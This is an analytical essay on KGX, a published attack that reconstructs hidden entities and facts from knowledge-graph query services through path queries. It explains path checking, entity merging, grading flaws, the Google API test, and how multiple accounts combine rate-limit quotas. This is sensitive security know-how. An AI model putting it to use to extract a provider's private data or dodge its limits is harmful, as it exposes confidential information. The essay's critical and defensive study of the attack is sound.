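On long paths, a correct answer may give little information about the anchor. *Counting Still Counts* compared five neural methods with a simple count that ignores the anchor. In the worked example, which asks what country Aaron Judge's baseball team is in, the count follows routes from any player, not just Judge, through any team to a country. The United States ties with Canada, and a second, cruder count correctly breaks the tie in favour of the United States. On three-hop queries over a harder version of the Freebase test set, in which every link in the query was missing from the training data, the count had a mean reciprocal rank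 of 3.9%, while the neural methods scored between 2.4% and 4.0%.

On complex queries, the neural methods' top answers overlapped little with the count's, so the methods were doing more than counting. Their errors also concerned missing facts, whereas the private facts in Xi's setting are in the training data. Still, the comparison shows that popular entities can look like good answers for almost any anchor. If E1 ranks high for every drug, finding it on D1's list is weak evidence that a gene connects the two. An attacker could detect this by sending queries with the same relations but starting from several other drugs.

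The second way to check a path is to run it backwards, which requires no scores. For the path from D1 to E1, the attacker starts at E1 and follows linked-to⁻¹ and then acts-on⁻¹. KGX accepts the path if D1 is among the answers. This check takes one more query per proposal and requires a service that accepts reverse relations.

On a lookup service, the reverse query adds no information, because a gene that leads from D1 to E1 also leads from E1 to D1. The check helps only to filter out chance hits from an embedding service. It can also reject true paths, because the service returns only its top ten answers. In the Freebase subset that Ren and colleagues used for Query2box, a two-hop test query had 131 correct answers on average, so even a perfect ranking would leave most of them out of the top ten. If a common disease leads back to hundreds of drugs, D1 may be a correct answer but rank 80th,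 and the check would then reject a true path.

In the toy graph, three of the four pairs of a drug and a disease pass in both directions. D1 with E2 fails, since no gene connects them. The attacker now has these validated paths:

- D1 –acts-on→ x –linked-to→ E1
- D2 –acts-on→ y –linked-to→ E1
- D2 –acts-on→ z –linked-to→ E2

All six facts are true, but x and y stand for the same gene.

### Merging the middle entities

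KGX looks for two validated paths that share an end and also share the relation next to that end. The first two toy paths qualify, because both arrive at E1 by linked-to. In general, take the paths

a –r₁→ x –r→ b and a′ –r₂→ y –r→ b.

To test whether x and y could be the same entity, KGX sends the conjunctive query

T . ∃V : r₁(a, V) ∧ r₂(a′, V) ∧ r(V, T).

Both branches must now meet at one entity V before continuing to the target. If b is a good answer, KGX merges x and y.

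The earlier conjunctive queries on the toy graph showed that a single gene can explain both paths to E1, so KGX merges x and y. The second and third paths also qualify for a test because they share D2 and the relation acts-on, but no gene is linked to both E1 and E2, so KGX keeps y and z separate. The result has two genes and five facts, and matches the toy graph except for the names.

Without merging, KGX extracted 94,490 entities from CyberKG, Xi's graph of software flaws. These entities form about 4.5 billion pairs. Comparing only paths with a shared end and relation removes most of the pairs before the attacker uses any queries on them.

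A positive answer shows that one gene is enough to explain both paths, but even on a lookup service it doesn't quite prove that they run through the same entity. D1 and D2 might share g1 and also act separately on other genes linked to E1. KGX adopts the simpler explanation, a single shared gene. Some hidden entities have exactly the same links as others, and no query can tell them apart.

An embedding service adds errors of its own. The merging query intersects two branches and then takes another hop, a shape called "ip". Ren and colleagues did not train Query2box on this shape, and on all three graphs it had the lowest HIT@3 of the nine shapes they tested. On the Freebase subset, its HIT@3 was 0.108, compared with 0.24 for two-hop paths. The "ip" queries also had about 594 correct answers on average, so a list of ten would omit most of them. If the list omits the answer that would justify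 a merger, KGX keeps two copies of one entity.

These scores do not measure how well merging works in KGX. The benchmark tests facts that the model never saw, and its difficulty varies with the choice of test queries. On the harder Freebase set, all five neural methods in *Counting Still Counts* did better on "ip" queries than on two-hop paths. QTO, one of the five, had a mean reciprocal rank of 13.5% on "ip" queries and 4.9% on two-hop paths.

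To test how much merging contributes, Xi ran KGX on CyberKG with and without it. Entity precision was 0.94 with merging and 0.03 without, because without merging, KGX extracted about 30 entities for every one that existed.

This ablation is strong evidence that merging removes duplicates. It does not establish that KGX merged the right entities, because merging distinct entities hardly lowers precision. If KGX wrongly combines three real genes into one, the extracted graph contains a single gene that can be matched to a real one. Entity precision is then perfect, and only recall falls, to one third.

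### When every pairwise check passes

A small counterexample produces exactly that error. Three drugs, A, B and C, share genes only in pairs:

- A and B act on gAB.
- B and C act on gBC.
- A and C act on gAC.

All three genes are hidden, and each is linked to the public disease E. No gene is linked to all three drugs. The graph has nine private facts, six linking drugs to genes and three linking genes to E.

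KGX finds one path from each drug to E, with unnamed genes x, y and z in the middle. All three paths reach E by linked-to, so KGX can test whether to merge their genes. It first queries for diseases linked to a gene that A and B both act on. E is a correct answer because of gAB, so KGX merges x and y. It then runs the same query for B and C. E is again correct, because of gBC, so KGX merges z with the other two. The remaining pair, A and C, would also pass this test.

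The merging is greedy, so the attack merges after each successful check and never revisits the decision. The extracted graph now has one gene, on which all three drugs act, and contains four facts instead of nine. If the grader matches the merged gene to gAB, the extracted fact that C acts on it is false and the other three are true. Fact precision is 3/4 and recall is 3/9.

KGX would have done better here without merging. Matching x, y and z to gAB, gBC and gAC respectively gives three real genes and six true facts, with no false ones. Recall would be 6/9 for facts and 100% for entities. However, that copy would not show that each gene has two drugs.

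The underlying mistake is to treat "can be the same" as transitive. If x is the same gene as y, and y is the same as z, then x is the same as z. But each check shows only that some gene fits two paths, and that gene can differ from one check to the next. Even if every pair of paths passes, there may be no single gene that fits them all.

The following table compares the true graph with the merged one on a lookup service:

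| Question | Answer from the true graph | Answer from the merged graph |
|---|---|---|
| Which diseases have a link to a gene that A acts on? | E | E |
| Which drugs act on a gene that A also acts on? | A, B, C | A, B, C |
| Which diseases have a link to a gene that A and B both act on? | E | E |
| Which diseases have a link to a gene that A, B and C all act on? | none | E |
| Which drugs act on a gene that A and B both act on? | A, B | A, B, C |

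The first two rows are path queries, and no path query of any length can separate the two graphs. The third row is KGX's merging test, which also gives the same answer on both. The fourth is a conjunctive query with three anchors:

T . ∃V : acts-on(A, V) ∧ acts-on(B, V) ∧ acts-on(C, V) ∧ linked-to(V, T).

It would return E if a single gene explained all three paths. The lookup service returns nothing, which proves the merger was wrong. The last row shows the same error with only two anchors, because C is absent. KGX's test misses the error because it checks only for the disease at the shared end.

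Together, the answers also show how to repair the graph. Each pair of drugs must share a gene linked to E. No two pairs can share the same gene, because it would then be common to all three drugs, so there must be at least three genes, one for each pair. An attacker who created a gene for each successful pairwise query, and combined genes only when a larger query allowed it, would recover all nine facts.

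Three anchors are not always enough. For example, if four drugs each act on a different set of three out of four genes, any three of the drugs share one gene, but no gene is shared by all four. The general rule for a lookup service is to test a merged entity with all its drugs as anchors at once. One such query can confirm a group of any size if the service accepts that many conditions.

On an embedding service, even the full query may not settle the matter, because such a service has no direct way to return an empty result. Suppose each drug's genes occupy a box in Query2box, the type of model behind the CyberKG test. If every two of the three boxes overlap, all three must share a region. This is because each box is an interval along every dimension, and the highest of the three lower ends and the lowest of the three upper ends belong either to the same interval or to two that overlap. The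 highest lower end is therefore below the lowest upper end, and all three intervals contain the stretch between them. The shared region may contain no genes, but applying linked-to moves and enlarges it, and E may well fall inside the result.

The model's actual intersection is even more permissive. Ren and colleagues compute a new box rather than taking the literal overlap of the old ones. Its centre is a weighted average of the old centres, and its size is the smallest of the old sizes multiplied by a learned number between 0 and 1. In one dimension, for example, a box from −1 to 1 and another from 9 to 11 do not overlap, but with equal weights the model still produces a box centred on 5 and ranks every entity by its distance from that box.

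The attacker would therefore have to judge from the score whether the three-anchor query has a real answer. Published benchmarks offer little guidance on how reliable that judgement would be, because mean reciprocal rank and HIT@K are computed only on queries that have correct answers, and the query in the counterexample has none. Where correct answers exist, a third condition does not generally make them harder to find. On the harder Freebase set in *Counting Still Counts*, all five neural methods scored higher with three conditions than with two. To test that judgement, the attacker could calibrate on public facts, comparing the scores for groups of three that share an entity with the scores for groups that overlap only in pairs.

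## How much of the hidden graph was recovered in tests?

Xi tested KGX on three simulated services and on Google's Knowledge Graph Search API. In the main simulated runs, KGX recovered 71% to 90% of the hidden entities and 65% to 90% of the private facts, and at least 80% of what it extracted was correct. Recall was lower on Google's API, and that result is much harder to interpret.

### Three simulated services

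Grading an extraction requires knowing what the private part of the graph contains, so Xi took three fully available graphs and treated part of each as private. Xi then simulated a service on top of them, using query-answering code from Stanford's SNAP project. The graphs were CyberKG, which combines public catalogues of software flaws and attack techniques; UMLS, which combines clinical vocabularies; and YAGO, which covers general knowledge.

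| Graph | Entities | Relations | Facts | Model | Private category | Hidden entities | Private facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberKG | 178,000 | 23 | 1.56 million | Query2box | vulnerability | 3,131 | 113,749 |
| UMLS | 400,000 | 176 | 4.84 million | GQE | gene | 17,475 | 638,616 |
| YAGO | 300,000 | 78 | 1.05 million | BetaE | therapy | 1,727 | 116,458 |

By default, the hidden entities in each graph formed one connected piece, and the attacker started with half of the public facts. KGX used half of its query budget to find more of them and the other half to query the private part of the graph.

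The hidden entities were unusually well connected. In YAGO they made up about 0.6% of all entities but took part in 11% of all facts, and in CyberKG the figures were about 2% and 7%. An entity with dozens of links lies on many paths, so the attack has many chances to find it. The results may not carry over to a provider whose hidden entities have only one or two links each.

### Grading entities that have no names

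The extracted entities are unnamed, so a grader has to decide which real entity each one stands for. Xi's procedure starts from the shared public entities. It pairs an extracted entity with a real one if their relations to already matched entities agree, then uses the new pair to match entities deeper in the graph. It aims to find the largest set of facts that the two graphs share, counting each fact at most once.

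Suppose an attack on the toy graph produced these five facts:

- D1 –acts-on→ x
- D2 –acts-on→ y
- x –linked-to→ E1
- x –linked-to→ E2
- y –linked-to→ E2

D1 acts only on g1, so x matches g1. D2 acts on both genes, but y fits g2 better because g2 is linked to E2. With this matching, four of the five extracted facts are true. The fifth, the link from x to E2, is false, and the extraction misses the true fact that D2 acts on g1. Precision and recall for facts are therefore both 4/5. For entities, both are 1, because x and y each have a match.

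Entity scores are more lenient than fact scores because an entity can count as recovered even if most of its facts are missing or wrong. In Xi's worked example, a single shared relation to a public entity is enough to pair an unnamed threat with a real one. Fact scores are therefore a better measure of the copy's quality.

Unlike the attacker, the grader can also see the true graph. If an extracted gene could stand for several real ones, the grader may choose the pairing that gives the most matches, which can make the score too high. The score can also be too low, because finding the largest common part of two big graphs is computationally hard, and a match grown step by step may be smaller than the best one.

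One of Xi's runs suggests that the grader can credit several extracted copies to the same real entity. On CyberKG without merging, KGX extracted only 3.4 facts per hidden entity, yet the grader counted 38 matched facts per matched entity, so it must have combined facts from several copies. High fact recall alone therefore does not show that the attacker has gathered everything about an entity in one place. This is less of a worry for the main CyberKG run, which used merging and extracted 44 facts per entity, compared with 36 in the true graph.

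Graph edit distance combines the remaining errors into one number, the fewest additions, deletions or changes of entities and facts needed to turn one graph into the other. The toy extraction needs two edits, to delete the false link and add the missing fact. Building the private part of the toy graph from nothing would take seven edits, to add two genes and five facts, so the attacker still has 2/7 as many edits to make as at the start.

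### The main results

| Graph | Entities extracted | Entity precision | Entity recall | Facts extracted | Fact precision | Fact recall | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberKG | 2,826 | 0.94 | 0.85 | 125,199 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 28,786 |
| UMLS | 15,128 | 0.82 | 0.71 | 510,951 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 249,071 |
| YAGO | 1,946 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 84,483 | 0.89 | 0.65 | 49,597 |

On UMLS, KGX recovered 440,900 true private facts without seeing any gene names. It also added about 70,000 false facts and missed about 198,000 true ones. On YAGO, the attack found nine in ten of the hidden therapies but missed over a third of the facts about them.

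Xi writes in the paper's introduction that the reconstructed graph reached over 94% precision and 90% recall, but the first figure is CyberKG's precision for entities and the second is its recall for facts. In the table, CyberKG has 94% precision and 85% recall for entities, and 82% precision and 90% recall for facts. CyberKG is also the graph with the best fact recall, so the claim describes the most favourable case.

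The edit distances given in the text also make the recovery look better than it was, because Xi divides them by the number of facts in the true and extracted graphs combined, which counts every shared fact twice. This gives 12% for CyberKG, 22% for UMLS and 25% for YAGO. If each edit counts as one, the distances are about 25%, 38% and 42% of the edits needed to build the private parts from nothing. Even an attacker who learned where all the errors were would still have a quarter to two fifths of the work left.

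Xi suggests that the attack did better on CyberKG than on YAGO because CyberKG's structure is simpler, with 23 types of relation against 78. But UMLS has 176, and its fact recall was slightly higher than YAGO's, though it also had twice the query budget. Each graph ran on a different embedding model, so the tests cannot separate the effect of the graph from the effect of the model. Running all three models on all three graphs would have separated the two.

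Merging may explain part of the low recall. KGX recovered 82% of the private facts in UMLS and 73% in YAGO without merging, but 69% and 65% with it. The loss could come from wrong mergers, or from merging checks using up queries that could have gone into finding more paths.

### Are remote entities harder to find?

Xi grouped the hidden genes in UMLS by their distance from the public part and concluded that the attack misses distant ones more often. The reported "unmatched ratios" are 39.8%, 42.2% and 71.7% at one, two and three hops. These are easily mistaken for the share of genes that the attack missed, but each one divides the number of unmatched genes by the number of matched ones. The shares are lower:

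| Distance from the public part | Matched | Unmatched | Share unmatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hop | 9,181 | 3,654 | 28% |
| Two hops | 3,208 | 1,353 | 30% |
| Three hops | 46 | 33 | 42% |

The difference between one and two hops is small enough to be noise. The rate at three hops is higher, but that group has only 79 genes. Distance therefore explains very few of the misses. Of the 5,040 unmatched genes, 3,654 were directly linked to a public entity.

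The 46 matches at three hops are odd. A path that starts and ends in the public part would need five hidden stops to pass through a gene three links away, but Xi's paths have at most three. Perhaps the distances follow the direction of the links, so some of these genes are closer to the public part than they seem. Or the grader may have matched them through paths that were partly wrong. Either way, this small group is weak evidence about how deep the attack can reach.

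### Other choices of what to hide

The main results hide one category per graph. Xi repeated the test with two other categories in each:

| Graph | Private category | True entities | Extracted | Entity precision / recall | Fact precision / recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberKG | mitigation | 10,260 | 11,972 | 0.73 / 0.85 | 0.66 / 0.79 |
| CyberKG | attack pattern | 455 | 1,041 | 0.42 / 0.95 | 0.61 / 0.98 |
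| UMLS | lab procedure | 33,025 | 35,746 | 0.69 / 0.75 | 0.81 / 0.70 |
| UMLS | protein | 29,729 | 23,452 | 0.80 / 0.63 | 0.73 / 0.70 |
| YAGO | medical test | 1,163 | 2,046 | 0.51 / 0.90 | 0.75 / 0.62 |
| YAGO | study and trial | 872 | 1,905 | 0.43 / 0.95 | 0.83 / 0.69 |

Xi concludes that KGX is insensitive to the category. This is fair for recall, which never falls below 0.62, but not for precision. In the three smallest categories, KGX extracted about twice as many entities as existed, and the attacker would have no easy way to notice the excess. Someone who used the copy to count CyberKG's attack patterns would get 1,041 instead of 455.

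Many of the surplus attack patterns are probably duplicates that KGX failed to merge. There were 608 surplus entities and 1,603 unmatched facts, or about 2.6 facts per surplus entity, which is close to the two facts that a path with one hidden stop contributes. Duplicates are a weaker explanation for YAGO, which had 27 unmatched facts per surplus medical test and 17 per surplus study, so those runs must also contain another kind of error.

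The attack-pattern run also shows why recall needs a second measure beside it. KGX recovered 98% of the private facts, the highest fact recall in the table. But correcting its reconstruction would still take 2,185 edits (the edit distance), compared with 3,063 to build the private part from nothing. The attacker had therefore saved less than a third of the edits, because the reconstruction contained so much to delete.

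### Scattered secrets

A real provider's secrets may be spread across the graph rather than sit in one connected piece. Xi simulated this by keeping the number and category of the hidden entities but choosing them at random. Recall rose on all three graphs:

| Graph | Private facts | Entity precision / recall | Fact precision / recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberKG | 181,659 | 0.82 / 0.95 | 0.85 / 1.00 |
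| UMLS | 286,961 | 0.92 / 0.88 | 0.85 / 0.91 |
| YAGO | 62,058 | 0.68 / 0.91 | 0.95 / 0.90 |

Xi's explanation is that scattered pieces have a simpler structure. A related reason is that a hidden entity chosen at random tends to have only public neighbours, so the attacker can name both ends of a two-hop path through it. In a connected block, some facts join two hidden entities, and the attack needs longer paths to find those facts.

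However, the random choice changed the number of private facts as well as the shape of the private part, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of shape. The number of private facts fell by about half on UMLS and YAGO and rose by 60% on CyberKG. Entity precision also fell on CyberKG and YAGO.

On CyberKG, KGX missed 148 hidden entities but only 382 private facts. The missed entities therefore had only a handful of facts each on average, compared with 58 private facts per hidden entity overall. This supports the suspicion that the attack works best on well-connected hidden entities.

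Xi could randomly pick a different set of the same size from the same category, so the category must contain more entities than the main test hid. So some vulnerabilities, genes and therapies probably stayed public in the main tests. The attacker's public copy could then include examples of the relations that led to hidden entities, and KGX could learn from them where such relations lead. A provider that withheld every gene would deny the attacker those examples, and the tests give no direct evidence of how KGX would do against such a provider.

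### Starting with less public knowledge

Cutting the attacker's initial knowledge from 50% to 25% of the public facts reduced recovery only slightly. On YAGO, entity recall fell from 0.90 to 0.88. Xi describes the results as acceptable when the attacker started with only seed entities, especially on the smaller graphs, CyberKG and YAGO.

Despite these results, KGX does need public knowledge. It can start with less because, to some extent, it can use one-hop queries to get more. When Xi kept the initial 50% but used no queries to enlarge it, performance dropped a lot, especially on UMLS.

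### How much is due to KGX itself?

Xi did not compare KGX with a simpler attack. The merging ablation removes one part of the method, but no test replaces the learned path search with a simpler one. One obvious alternative would be to list the few relation sequences that can lead from one public category through the hidden category to another, such as acts-on followed by linked-to in the toy graph, and try each on random pairs of entities. Another would be to predict private links from the public copy alone, without querying the service.

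The missing comparison matters most when using the scores to judge how much the service leaks. If a model trained only on public facts could guess half of the private ones, half of KGX's recall would reflect how predictable the graph is, and stopping the leak through the service would not protect those facts. If the crude search did as well as KGX, the danger would be greater than the paper suggests, because an attacker would not need to build KGX.

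A random baseline would also help calibrate the grader. The grader computes the largest possible overlap, and CyberKG has only 23 relations, so even a graph of invented facts would match the true one in places. The scores are probably far too high to be due to chance alone, but the share due to chance is unknown. Xi also gives a single figure for each setting and doesn't indicate how much the results would vary if the attack were repeated.

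### The Google test

The simulations show that KGX can work on a service whose designer follows the paper's assumptions. Xi tested KGX on a real service, Google's Knowledge Graph Search API, giving it a million queries and half of the public facts. The private category was medical topics.

| Private part | Hidden entities | Private facts | Entity precision / recall | Fact precision / recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
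| Connected | 45,024 | 1,122,663 | 0.80 / 0.57 | 0.85 / 0.61 |
| Scattered | 45,024 | 622,063 | 0.79 / 0.64 | 0.93 / 0.81 |

With only a quarter of the public facts, precision was still at least 0.65 and recall at least 0.47. Xi calls the performance comparable with that on the simulated services. This is true of precision, but entity recall on the connected private part is well below 0.71, the lowest figure in the main simulations.

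KGX's 61% recovery rate was measured on a reference graph that Xi built, not on data Google was hiding. Xi had to create this graph because Google does not publish its own. Xi took facts from Freebase and Wikidata, two public sources for Google's graph, turned each fact into a natural-language query and sent it to the API. Xi assembled the answers into a graph of 1.37 million entities, 780 relations and 9.65 million facts, then declared part of it private.

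So the experiment's own filter, not Google, hid the medical topics. The API had helped supply the facts that the attack later "recovered". Anything Google really does withhold could not have entered the reference graph, so the test would have counted finding it as an error. An attacker who wanted these facts could have downloaded Freebase and Wikidata, which would also have provided the names.

The test also has a circularity problem. Suppose the API returns a disease for a query about a drug only because the disease's description contains the drug's name. If Wikidata links the two, that answer adds the link to the reference graph. When KGX later sends a similar query, the API returns the same disease because of the same word match, and the grader counts a success. The test would then partly measure whether the API answers consistently, and it would not establish that the API followed a chain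 of relations in Google's graph.

### Can Google's interface answer a path query at all?

Google's documentation gives reason to doubt it. The API searches for entities, and Google lists typical uses such as ranking notable entities, completing words in a search box and annotating content. According to Google's reference page, the API returns each entity's identifier, name, types, descriptions, image, web address and score, but not its relations to other entities.

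Course slides from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, also state that Google's graph holds many properties of its entities, but the public service gives users "no relations".

Relations can still appear indirectly in text. The sample response for Taylor Swift has no field linking her to Nashville, but it includes a short text that mentions she moved there. A reader, or a program that extracts facts from text, could recover the link. Since every user can read the text, this would be ordinary collection of public information, and it does not need an unnamed entity in the middle of a path.

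The answers to Xi's own test question, "How to mitigate network vulnerabilities?", also look more like the results of a keyword search than of following a "mitigate-by" relation. The best match was the book *Network Security Assessment*. Three of the other five were companies, and one was a course with "network security" and "vulnerabilities" in its title. The only countermeasure on the list, privilege separation, ranked fourth.

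The reported scores may still be right. A text search can return related entities often enough for an attack to extract something from them, and the reference graph was a reasonable way to measure how much. But the simulations deserve more weight, mainly because KGX infers a chain of relations from each answer. The simulated services were designed to follow such a chain, while Google's documentation does not describe doing so.

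The service has changed little in the relevant respects. As of August 2026, Google still offered a Basic edition of the API but recommended an Advanced edition for new projects. Both return lists of entities, but their sample responses no longer include a score, so an attacker would have to check paths by reversing them. Some Advanced responses include an entity's Wikidata identifier, which makes it easier to link Google's entities to Wikidata's open relations and build a public copy.

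### Evidence from real providers

The Google test is Xi's only experiment on a deployed service, and the paper cites no case in which someone stole a provider's private graph through path queries. MITRE's leak of the addresses of unpatched systems doesn't count as one, because the addresses were in a published advisory, so nobody had to infer them from other answers.

A stronger field test would need the cooperation of a provider that accepts path queries and has itself chosen which part of its graph to keep private. The provider could let an outside team run the attack and then grade the extracted graph internally, without revealing the true one. This would avoid the circularity of the Google experiment. It would also include whatever the simulations leave out, such as unusual access rules, gaps in the stored facts and secrets with very few links.

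## How many queries does it take, and do rate limits stop it?

Xi allowed KGX 500,000 queries for CyberKG and YAGO, and 1,000,000 for UMLS and Google's API. At Google's free allowance of 100,000 calls a day, those queries would take five and ten days. Daily limits like this slow the attack but don't stop it. A low cap on each user's total queries could do more, provided users can't open more accounts.

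### The price of a recovered fact

Dividing each budget by the number of true private facts that KGX recovered in the main runs gives an average price:

| Graph | Query budget | True private facts recovered | Queries per fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberKG | 500,000 | 102,313 | 4.9 |
| UMLS | 1,000,000 | 440,900 | 2.3 |
| YAGO | 500,000 | 75,325 | 6.6 |
| Google | 1,000,000 | 686,732 | 1.5 |

These figures include the half of the query budget that KGX spends on the public part. The extraction half alone takes 0.7 queries per fact on Google. The number can be below one because a path with one hidden stop contributes two facts, and a path with three contributes four.

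Even so, some of Xi's totals are hard to explain if each query yielded only one path. Without merging, KGX extracted 1.7 million facts from UMLS, or 3.4 for every query in the extraction half. Since Xi's paths contribute at most four facts each, almost every query would have had to yield a path of nearly the maximum length. More likely, KGX often took several paths from one list of ten answers. If so, a provider that only counts queries would underestimate the leak.

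The number of queries per fact also depends on how many facts are hidden. When Xi hid CyberKG's attack patterns, which have only 2,608 private facts, KGX recovered 2,559 of them at an average of 195 queries each. KGX keeps querying until its budget runs out, so the averages show what a fixed budget yielded. An attacker who stopped earlier might have found most of the facts with far fewer queries, lowering the average.

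### Dividing the budget

The default splits the query budget evenly between enlarging the surrogate graph and extraction. When Xi moved more of the budget to the surrogate, precision and recall both rose at first, because a fuller surrogate leads to better proposals. Eventually too few queries remained for extraction. On UMLS and YAGO, recall fell sharply once the surrogate's share passed about 70%, and Xi suggests a share of 30% to 50% for UMLS.

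An attacker who starts with only seed entities needs to use a larger share of queries on the public part. In that setting, results on CyberKG kept improving as the share rose from 50% to 90%. As the split varied, precision and recall changed faster on Google than on the simulated services.

KGX must also divide its extraction queries between exploration (random pairs) and exploitation (pairs near earlier hits). A mix beat either strategy alone in every case, but the best mix varied, and Xi suggests finding it by experiment. That is easier for Xi than for an attacker, who can't check results against the true graph. The attacker could test mixes by setting aside some public facts and trying to recover them, though private facts may have a different structure.

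Returns diminish as the budget grows, because more and more queries lead to facts that KGX already has. A simple model gives an idea of the effect. Suppose each successful query hits a private fact at random, whether or not KGX has found it before. After q extraction queries, recall is

1 − e^(−q/c),

where c is a constant. CyberKG's 90% recall after 250,000 extraction queries implies that c is about 109,000. By the end of the run, each new fact would cost about 9.5 extraction queries, compared with an average of 2.4. Going from 90% to 99% would take roughly another 250,000.

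On the same curve, a provider that halved the number of extraction queries would still leave recall at 68%, and would have to cap them at about 11,500 to hold recall to 10%. In a real graph, some facts are easier to hit than others, so an attacker would probably get the well-connected ones sooner than the model predicts and the rest later. Xi found that recall on Google was still growing substantially with the budget, so KGX had not found everything it could there after a million queries.

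### How long would real limits delay the attack?

Xi's figure of 100,000 free calls a day comes from Google's *Usage Limits*, which sets this allowance per project, Google's unit for a developer's application. Google Cloud now lists a default of 60 requests a minute per project. Under both policies, developers can request higher quotas.

Other data services have very different limits. The National Vulnerability Database, a US government catalogue and one of CyberKG's sources, accepts five requests in any 30 seconds, or 50 from users with a key, according to its *Getting Started*. The US National Library of Medicine, which runs UMLS, allows 20 requests a second from each internet address under its *API Terms of Service*. Germany's national tourist board (DZT) has a knowledge graph that accepts SPARQL queries. It limits each key to 10 requests a second, 100 a minute, 1,000 an hour and 10,000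 a day, according to DZT's *Rate Limits*. Enigma, which sells data about US businesses, allows 2,000 searches a day on its free plan. Its paid plans don't limit the number of searches, but the cheaper ones allow at most 20 a second.

Most of these interfaces do not answer path queries, so KGX would not necessarily work on them. But their limits show how long a realistic restriction would delay it:

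| Limit | 500,000 queries | 1,000,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Enigma, free plan: 2,000 a day | 250 days | 500 days |
| DZT: 10,000 a day | 50 days | 100 days |
| NVD, no key: 10 a minute | 35 days | 69 days |
| Google Cloud: 60 a minute | 5.8 days | 11.6 days |
| Google, free allowance: 100,000 a day | 5 days | 10 days |
| NVD, with key: 100 a minute | 3.5 days | 6.9 days |
| NLM: 20 a second | 7 hours | 14 hours |

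All of these limits restrict speed. Even at ten answers a minute, someone who can wait 35 days gets 500,000. A daily quota has the same weakness because it resets every night. Xi's query budget caps the total and never resets, so once KGX has used it up, the attacker has only what KGX has already found.

Delay can still protect a secret that expires. If a company patches its systems within a month, a list of its unpatched flaws that takes 35 days to extract will be out of date by the time the attacker has it. Delay does little to protect a drug company's gene data, which may stay valuable for years. It also gives the provider time to notice the attack.

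These limits usually exist to keep servers running, so it would be unfair to judge them as privacy measures. NLM says it limits requests to prevent overload, and NVD explains how to download its complete dataset with few requests.

### Accounts, prices and suspicious patterns

An attacker with several accounts can combine their quotas. On Google Cloud, use in one project does not reduce the quota of another, so ten projects together could send a million queries in about 28 hours. NVD issues one key per email address, but one person can have many addresses.

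Terms of use add some deterrence. NVD forbids users to share keys and may monitor their use of the service. It may temporarily or permanently block anyone its administrators believe is trying to get round the limits. NLM's drug-information interfaces raise the limit from 20 to 100 requests a second for users who supply a key from their UMLS licence. That would speed up extraction, but NLM would know whose licence it was. A cap per verified organisation is also harder to evade by registering more accounts than a cap per email address.

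Charging per query is another control. At an illustrative one cent per query, the CyberKG run would cost $5,000, or about five cents per recovered fact, and the UMLS run would cost $10,000, or about two cents per fact. A competitor might think that cheap. Recovering the attack patterns would cost almost $2 per fact if the attacker used the whole budget. Pricing can also remove a cap, since a customer who moves from Enigma's free plan to a paid one no longer has a daily limit.

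Counting requests is less useful if one request can return many results. Each path query on the toy service starts from a single drug, but a SPARQL query can cover every drug-disease pair linked by a gene. If the service removed only the genes from the result, one request would return all three pairs in the toy graph and could return thousands in a real one. The provider would also have to limit the size of the results.

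KGX's queries also form patterns that a provider could look for. Exploitation produces many similar queries from neighbouring anchors, and checking without confidence scores produces pairs of forward and reverse queries. The provider knows which relation sequences lead through the private part of the graph, so it could put a low lifetime cap on queries that use them and leave the rest unrestricted.

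Detection is difficult because honest users ask such questions too. A researcher comparing related drugs would also send similar queries from neighbouring anchors. An attacker could also spread the work over several accounts or mix in ordinary questions. Xi did not test detection or rate limits, but other researchers tested rate limits in 2026 on a GraphRAG system, in which a language model answers from a knowledge graph.

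### What does exact reconstruction cost in theory?

Theorists have studied the simpler problem of finding every directed link in a graph when only the names of its n nodes are known. A reachability query tests whether a directed path leads from node u to node v. Testing every ordered pair takes about n² queries, so theorists study when fewer are enough. Most of this work excludes a link from u to v if a longer path also leads from u to v.

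Trees are the favourable case. In a rooted tree, exactly one path leads from the root to each node. Wang and Honorio (2016), in *Reconstructing a Bounded-Degree Directed Tree Using Path Queries*, gave a method for trees in which no node has more than d links:

1. Pick two nodes at random and find the nodes on the route between them, using reachability queries to put them in order.
2. Work out where each remaining node hangs from this route. A binary search does this in about log n queries per node.
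3. Look for a link on the route that divides the tree into two reasonably large parts. If there isn't one, start again with another pair.
4. Cut the tree at that link and repeat the procedure on each part.

The expected number of queries is at most a constant times dn log² n, or a constant times dn log³ n if random errors force the user to repeat queries and take a majority vote. For n = 100,000 nodes and d = 5, the error-free bound is about 140 million queries, ignoring the constant, compared with 10 billion for querying all pairs.

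A counting argument shows that no method can do much better. The n nodes can form a single chain in n! different orders, and each chain is a tree. N yes-or-no answers have only 2^N possible combinations, so telling the chains apart requires

2^N ≥ n!, and therefore N ≥ log₂(n!),

which grows like n log n. For 1,000 nodes, that is at least 8,530 queries. Bastide and Groenland (2023), in *Tight distance query reconstruction for trees and graphs without long induced cycles*, later proved that the cost must also rise with the number of links per node. For sufficiently large trees with at most Δ + 1 links per node, even a randomised method needs at least (1/50) Δn log_Δ n queries.

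Adding one link to a tree can remove its advantage in query count. Janardhanan and Reyzin (2020) proved this in *On Learning a Hidden Directed Graph with Path Queries* using a "caterpillar", a long chain with one leaf hanging from each node. Adding a link from one leaf to another further down changes only the answer to the query about those two leaves, because every chain node that leads to the first leaf already leads to the second. A user who already knows the whole caterpillar must still test pairs of leaves until the right one turns up. A caterpillar with n nodes has about n²/8 such pairs, or about 125,000 for 1,000 nodes.

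A shallow tree takes fewer queries. Afshar and Goodrich (2022), in *Exact Learning of Multitrees and Almost-Trees Using Path Queries*, showed that O(n log n + nh) queries are enough for a tree with one extra link, where h is the length of the longest path, and that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. Their method needs only about log n rounds, and the queries within a round do not depend on one another, so an attacker with many accounts could send them in parallel.

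Afshar and Goodrich also studied graphs with several roots and at most one path between any two nodes. Their method takes O(*an* log *n*) queries for a graph with *a* roots. The number of roots matters for a drug graph, where every drug may be a root because no link leads to it.

Reconstructing an arbitrary acyclic graph (one with no directed loops) requires on the order of n² queries in the worst case. Wang and Honorio show this by dividing the nodes into two halves and allowing links only from the first half to the second. Each of the n²/4 possible links can be present or absent, which makes 2^(n²/4) different graphs, so distinguishing them all takes at least n²/4 yes-or-no answers. Having few links does not help in the worst case, because if the graph has a single link, only one of about n² queries gets a yes, and a method without random choices may find it last.

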